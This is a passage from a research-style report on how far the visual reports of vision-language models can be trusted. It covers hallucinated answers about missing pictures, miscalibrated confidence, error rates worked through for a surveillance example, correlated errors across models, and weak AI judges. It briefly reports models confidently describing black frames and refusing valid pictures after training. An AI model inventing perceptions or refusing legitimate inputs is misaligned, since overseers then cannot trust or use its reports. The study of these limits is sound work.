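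GPT-6 Astra's accuracy without pictures is low partly because it withheld 536 answers, which count as wrong. It got about 222 of the 580 questions it did answer right, or 38%, while Gemini 4 Argon got 32% of its attempted answers right. The difference between accuracy with and without pictures therefore depends on both how much a model uses the picture and how willing it is to abstain.

### Is the missing picture detectable inside the model?

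When a picture is missing, a model may invent an answer because nothing in it responds to the absence, or because that response does not affect its answer. Hong and Quan (*To See or To Please*, 2026) gave nine open-weight models 1,000 questions each, with a black frame in place of the picture. They checked whether the frame made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable, whether it changed the probabilities of the words in the answer, and whether the model still committed to an answer.

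In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the black frame had both effects and the model still invented an answer. In another 47.8%, it had both effects and the model refused. In most of the remaining cases, the frame hardly changed the probabilities of the answer. Results varied widely between models. The two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% and 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B invented an answer in 72%. Within a generation, larger models did not invent fewer answers. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share of invented answers rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version to 40.1% in the 72-billion one. Earlier versions of the paper put the overall share of invented answers at 75.9% because their rule counted many outright refusals as inventions.

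A simple classifier given each model's internal activity could tell the black frame from the real picture with at least 99% accuracy. This is an easy test because a black frame differs from a photograph in almost every pixel, but the result shows that loss of this information did not cause the invented answers. In a sample checked by two people, 20 of 25 invented answers gave the reader no sign of the black frame. "Invented" may be too harsh a word for some of these answers, because about a third of the questions asked whether an object was present, and "no" is true of a black frame.

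An ungrounded answer is harder to recognise when the model does have the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and as grounded if the model said it could not answer without the picture. They trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the internal activity of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, using pairs of rephrased questions about the same picture. The classifiers were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 45% to 67% for a classifier that had only the text of the answers. The models' internal activity therefore seems to carry a weak signal of whether an answer is grounded.

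Classifiers that used the difference between a model's activity with and without the picture did much better, scoring up to 98%. But they had an unfair advantage, because the labels depend on the model's reply without the picture, and the difference includes activity from that run. The labels are also debatable, since a model can use the picture and still give the same answer it would have given without it.

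Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the picture. In the other, its internal activity resembles its response to a picture, although it received none. They base this on the radiology questions, which contain few textual clues and gave the clearest signal. If they are right, removing textual clues from training data would reduce only the first kind.

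### When the written report ignores the signal

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared models' token probabilities with their stated confidence on the same answers. Two small open-weight models identified dishes in 100 photographs, which he degraded in six ways at three levels. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition. The average probability of its answer tokens separated right from wrong answers much better than its stated confidence did, with areas under the ROC curve mostly above 0.9.

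Many of these areas rest on very few errors. The model made only one mistake on the original photographs. Strong glare is a better test, with 13 mistakes and areas of 0.91 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence. Near-darkness caused 78 mistakes, and neither signal was much use, with areas of 0.62 for token probability and 0.68 for stated confidence. Accuracy fell to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, yet both kinds of confidence stayed almost as high as before.

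This failure seems to contradict the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models became less confident as the difference between two patches vanished. A likely explanation is that token scores measure how strongly a model prefers one answer, whatever the reason. When two patches are nearly equal, the model has little other reason to prefer either one. In a dark photograph of food, it may still prefer one of the listed dishes because that dish is common. Averaging over tokens can also hide uncertainty, because once a model has written the first part of a dish's name, the rest is nearly certain. A high score therefore does not prove that the model saw anything.

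*VL-Calibration* (2026) tries to make stated confidence more informative by training models to give separate confidences for what they see and how they reason. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this approach by varying parts of the text that Qwen3-VL-8B writes before it gives its confidence. The stated visual confidence hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases before the training and in 70% to 79% after it. This confidence is evidently not a summary of the preceding description, though it may still depend on the picture.

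How often a model abstains depends heavily on the instructions in the prompt. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave three small open-weight models questions that could not be answered from the accompanying pictures. Telling the models to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question. Telling them to refuse any request that "should not be answered", without mentioning evidence, raised it by 18 to 41 points. A refusal therefore does not prove that a model detected the lack of evidence.

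These results fit together if detecting missing evidence and acting on it are separate steps. In that case, the wording of the prompt shifts the model's criterion for abstaining, not its sensitivity. A high refusal rate on missing pictures also has to be compared with the refusal rate on valid ones, because a model that always refused would score 100% on the missing pictures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that training stopped models from answering questions about blank images, but they still answered when given an incorrect picture of the expected type, and they began to refuse some valid pictures.

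A model that handles missing pictures well does not necessarily handle faint or damaged ones well. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading models and found that they abstained when evidence was absent but tried to answer when it was degraded or contradictory. The degraded case matters most for studying perceptual limits because stimuli near a threshold are degraded evidence.

### What an outside user can obtain

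Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence or allow it to abstain, but reading token scores usually requires open weights or special access. Hong and Quan left out closed models for this reason. Kumaran and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, could read the scores of Gemini Flash 3. They still had to cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length, because the scores stop being informative once the answer appears in the text. Users of commercial models therefore mostly have to rely on stated confidence and abstention, the two signals that depend most on wording.

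Researchers can test whether a picture affected a model's output, without access to its internals, by asking the same question again without the picture. If the answer and the description stay the same, the picture may have contributed nothing. They can also check separately whether the picture is relevant to the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) did this with a CLIP encoder, which needs no access to the model that answers. Across 14 models, the check reduced the rate of answers given without relevant visual evidence from 57–75% to 7.5%. However, it classified only 83.5% of cases correctly as related, unrelated or blank, and a check for unrelated pictures will not detect that a relevant picture is too faint to read.

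No published study seems to have measured how a current commercial model's stated confidence and rate of abstention change as a stimulus fades from clear to invisible. An experimenter could measure this by adding a "cannot tell" option and a confidence rating to a contrast experiment and including some blank pictures among the trials. If the model accurately reports what it can see, "cannot tell" answers should become common at the same contrast where its forced choices fall to chance.

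## How should measured limits decide which visual reports to trust?

A model's stated confidence and refusals depend too much on the prompt for an overseer to use them to decide which reports to trust. Measured error rates are a better basis, but with the same error rates, one kind of report can be reliable and another nearly useless.

Suppose a model checks night-time footage of a loading yard in ten-second clips. For each clip, it reports either that a person came in or that nothing happened. Someone comes in during 1% of the clips.

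### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the model has a hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 18%, roughly those of LLaVA-1.5 on the POPE photographs before the attempted fix. In 10,000 clips, a little over a day of recording, there are 100 entries, and the model reports 91 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1,782 (18%) of the 9,900 empty clips. So 91 of its 1,873 alarms are correct, or about 5%. Of its 8,127 reports that nothing happened, 9 are wrong, or about 0.1%.

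These rates correspond to a d′ of 2.26 and a criterion of −0.21. The overseer can make the model stricter without changing its d′:

| Criterion c | Entries reported (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Alarms that are right | "Nothing happened" reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.21 | 91 | 1,782 | 5% | 0.11% |
| +0.50 | 74 | 513 | 13% | 0.28% |
| +1.00 | 55 | 165 | 25% | 0.46% |
| +2.04 | 18 | 8 | 70% | 0.82% |

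The last row has the fewest errors in total. *Online Supplement 1*, which accompanies a study of decision aids, gives this criterion as

c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of clips with an event. The model then makes only 90 errors in 10,000 clips, but 82 of them are missed entries, and a model that never raised an alarm would make just 100 errors. The formula treats a missed intruder and a needless check as equally bad. If a miss is worse, the overseer should divide (1 − p)/p by the number of needless checks that one miss is worth. The original criterion of −0.21 is the right one if that number is about 160.

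A report of "nothing happened" can also have a low error rate because events are rare. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates from the lane-change test (20% hits and 13% false alarms), that report would be wrong 0.92% of the time in the yard. An overseer who used no model and always assumed that nothing happened would do almost as well, with an error rate of 1%.

A fairer measure is how much a report changes the odds of an event. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds by H/F, and a report that nothing happened multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F). A factor of 1 means the report carries no information. The two factors are 5.1 and 0.11 for the yard model, and 1.5 and 0.92 with the lane-change rates.

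### Rules for the yard

A model's rates will differ from one part of the picture to another. A person at the loading dock may be 300 pixels tall, and one at the far fence only 20. When the model reports nothing, there is no figure to measure, so the overseer has to ask how large, bright and long-lasting an entry at that spot would have been. Staged entries at several distances and light levels give the hit rates, and ordinary empty clips give the false-alarm rates. The following rules could then apply:

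| Report | What the measurements show | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|
| "A person came in", near the dock | High d′, but most alarms are false | Switches on a light at once, but gets a second source before calling the police |
| "Nothing happened", near the dock | High d′ and few misses | Accepts it |
| "Nothing happened", at the dark fence | d′ near zero | Treats it as no information and adds a lamp or a motion sensor |
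| "Nobody touched the gate" | The event can fit between two sampled frames | Treats it as no information until the frame rate is higher |
| "The van was speeding" | No measured threshold for speed | Calculates the speed from the van's position in two frames |
| "The driver loaded the pallet and left" | A bias towards the usual course of events | Checks the frames that should show the loading |

Low confidence can be a reason to check a report that these rules would accept. High confidence should not be a reason to accept a report from the dark fence, because models can remain confident when a picture is almost black. The overseer should ask about physical facts ("Is the gate open?") rather than appearances, and include some clips from a covered camera to test whether the model describes a yard it cannot see.

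Staging entries keeps the hit rate up to date with much less work than having a person watch a random sample of the clips in which the model reported nothing. At an error rate of 0.11%, the person would have to watch about 900 of those clips to find one missed entry.

Counts need a separate rule because a model can list objects correctly and still report the wrong total. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) showed GPT-6.1 a drawing with 173 shapes. It listed all 173 correctly, then gave totals that added up to 188. Across 50 such drawings, asking for the list first and having a program count the entries cut the model's counting error by 85%. An overseer who wants to know how many pallets are in the yard should therefore ask for a list with positions and have a program count the entries.

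### When does a second source help?

A second observer with the same rates as the first, but independent errors, would raise the probability that an alarm is right from 5% to about 20% if it also reported an entry. A pair can do slightly better by sharing the strength of their evidence instead of only "yes" or "no". The best they can reach is

d′_pair = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

which requires weighting each observer's evidence in proportion to its d′. Two observers with a d′ of 2.26 reach 3.19. If they keep the hit rate at 91%, their false-alarm rate falls from 18% to 3%, and 22% of their alarms are right.

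Shared errors reduce this gain. If two equally good observers have noise with a correlation of ρ, their combined sensitivity is at most d′√(2/(1 + ρ)), where d′ is the sensitivity of each alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair's d′ is only 2.61 and 8% of its alarms are right. With a correlation of 1, the second observer adds nothing.

Current models share many errors. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 multimodal models from eight families on three benchmarks and estimated that they were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On one benchmark, a weighted vote of all 17 was 0.4 points more accurate than the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions there, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Errors were more strongly correlated within families (0.67) than between them (0.53), so choosing a model from another developer helps only a little. *Correlated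 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more strongly correlated among language models from the same developer, and among more accurate models.

Models can even agree confidently on an answer that has no basis in the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 questions on which three independently trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while ignoring the relevant part of the picture. These questions were selected as the worst cases, so they show that such agreement occurs, but not how often.

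Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. When Shi and colleagues had models click on a named target in 260 screenshots, GPT-6.1 made 23 errors. A second call to GPT-6.1 disagreed with 4 of the 23, and Gemini 3.8 disagreed with 14. Gemini also disagreed more often when GPT-6.1 was right, so it flagged 14% of all items for checking, compared with 4% for the second call. When both checks were adjusted to flag about 7% of items, Gemini caught 9 errors and the second call caught 6, so the advantage of using a different model was modest.

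Giving a model a new view of the scene can help more than taking a vote over repeated answers from the same view. On 200 of the screenshots, letting Gemini 3.8 look again at an enlarged section raised its share of correct clicks from 64.5% to 87.5%, while a vote over three clicks on the full screenshot left it almost unchanged. GPT-6.1 was already at 88.5%, and its gain was too small to rule out chance.

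When a model wrongly reports that an object is absent, adding other models is particularly unlikely to correct the error. In photographs of shop shelves, aerial views and pictures used for counting, a single call to another model found at most 9% of the objects that GPT-6.1 had missed three times. A motion sensor or a lamp is therefore likely to help more at the yard's dark fence than a second multimodal model.

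### A person as the second source

People also make poor use of a second opinion. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked 113 people whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. On half of the trials, they first saw the answer from an automated aid with a d′ of 3, which they knew was right 93% of the time.

The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54 on average. That left them 1.00 below the ideal combination and 0.29 below what they would have reached by letting the better of the two, person or aid, make every decision. They shifted their criterion towards the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave the strength of its evidence, but this made no measurable difference. The strength was a number such as 2.14, and participants knew only that a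 higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right.

The task was artificial, but *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the inefficiency in a more realistic setting. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve even professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information when they were not.

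Across many tasks, people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data with only small human checks, but the researchers' conventional 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination in that earlier analysis beat both partners when the person was stronger (+0.46) and did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

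The best argument for measuring a model's limits separately for each kind of report is that an overseer cannot learn from an overall score that the model is better than a guard at watching the dock for ten hours but worse at watching the fence. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison does not establish the cause.

When a person and a model judge the same clip, the person should decide before seeing the model's report. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used 10 existing datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person settles any disagreement. In all 10 datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

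When the AI was right and an advised person had initially disagreed, the person switched only 34% of the time, whereas the independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Using a tie-breaker did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The procedure depends on the AI being right in most disagreements, which will rarely be true of alarms about rare events.

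Better confidence reports may help people too. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A 0.1 increase in the area under the ROC curve for confidence was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points over the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

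None of these experiments gave people a map of what a model can and cannot see, so they do not show that such a map would improve an overseer's decisions. Participants who knew their aid was 93% reliable still used it badly, which suggests that giving a guard a table of thresholds may achieve little. It is probably safer to build the rules into the software, so that the guard's screen shows "not monitored" for the dark fence instead of "nothing happened".

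### A model as the judge

An overseer with too many reports for people to check might ask another model to grade them. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues tested this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (April 2026) with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They took good answers to questions about pictures, and good generated pictures, and planted 40 kinds of error in them, such as a wrong colour, an object that was not there or a shadow pointing towards the light. People reviewed each change. The table shows how often the planted error did not change the grading model's verdict, with the range across the four models.

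| How the model judged | Errors in text about pictures | Errors in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, simple prompt | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| One answer, aspect by aspect | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| One answer, with a correct one for reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |
| Two answers side by side, aspect by aspect | 12–16% | 18–26% |

Khan and colleagues recommend side-by-side comparison for this reason. But the table shows only misses, and a judge can avoid misses by objecting to everything. The study also included changes that reviewers considered harmless, which can be used to measure false alarms. With the simple prompt for text, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score for 68% of the real errors and 57% of the harmless changes. If a changed score counts as "yes, there is an error", its d′ is about 0.3. The same calculation gives less than 0.4 for every model and every method of scoring a single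 answer without a reference.

Models that judged two versions side by side had the same problem. When given aspects and rules to follow, Gemini preferred the original to a version with a real error in 88% of cases, but 88% of the harmless changes also affected its verdict. If it usually preferred the original in those cases too, it hardly distinguished errors from harmless edits. Some of the harmless changes may be borderline, because they began as attempts to plant an error, and newer models may judge better. Still, these results give no reason to accept a report because another model has approved it.

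A self-check has a similar weakness. When Shi and colleagues asked models to edit their own lists of what was on a screen, the models confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate. In the yard, the second model should instead answer the original question from the clip without seeing the first model's report.

### Who has to state the limits?

Overseers can measure some limits themselves, but developers could provide many of them. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with instructions that cover their "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance" and their level of accuracy, "including its metrics", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

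This wording would allow perceptual thresholds but does not require them, and a single percentage-correct score might well satisfy it. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, treats what the transparency and accuracy rules mean in practice as an open question.

Other fields already report performance in a more useful form. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes how often face-recognition algorithms wrongly match different people and how often they fail to match the same person. In medical imaging, reader studies compare doctors' ROC curves with and without an aid. A developer of the yard model could likewise report its hit and false-alarm rates at several figure sizes and light levels, along with the frame rate, image size and prompt used in the test.

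### Objections

Measurements of a model's limits no longer apply once the developer releases a new version. Colour scores on *HumanSightBench*, for example, rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The stimuli and the human results remain valid, so only the model's answers need replacing. Replacing them can be cheap. All the calls in a 600-screenshot test by Shi and colleagues, which compared several methods and three models, cost $44.93. After an update, the overseer should send every report to a second source until the new results are in. Unannounced changes are harder to handle, because the overseer can detect them only by regularly repeating a small set of staged clips.

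Laboratory results may also fail to transfer. Counting from a list, which worked well on drawings, changed GPT-6.1's error by only +0.4% on aerial photographs and −2.4% on document pages. On the drawings, the model had detected the shapes but added them up wrongly, whereas on the real images it had missed objects. A laboratory test is therefore more useful for deciding what to check on site than for certifying a model.

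A few local examples can improve a default rule considerably. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues had to decide for each type of image whether to delete objects that a second call did not confirm. Wrong decisions added an average of 0.43 errors per image under the default rule, and 0.17 after the rule was corrected using five labelled images.

Publishing a map of a model's limits could help people who want to hide. An intruder who knows that the model misses figures under 20 pixels could stay near the far fence. Secrecy offers limited protection, since anyone with access to the same model can run the tests, and it prevents other overseers from learning about the weakness. A reasonable compromise is to publish the model's general limits but keep each site's layout and thresholds private. The overseer should also cover known gaps with a sensor that fails under different conditions.

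The last objection is that human sight may be the wrong standard. Some models detect compression traces or fine patterns that people miss, and training that ability away would be a mistake. Human sight also has weaknesses. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture, each altered to make a neural network classify it as a different object. When asked which looked more like a cat, people chose the version altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 levels. The effect is small, since people still saw the real object clearly, but it means a human check is not completely independent of a model's errors.

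When a model and a guard work together, the model adds the most if it sees as well as the guard but makes unrelated errors. A model that makes the same errors is easy for the guard to understand but adds little. Reports should therefore be judged by whether they are true. Human thresholds are still worth measuring because they show which of the model's reports a person can check by looking and which need an instrument.
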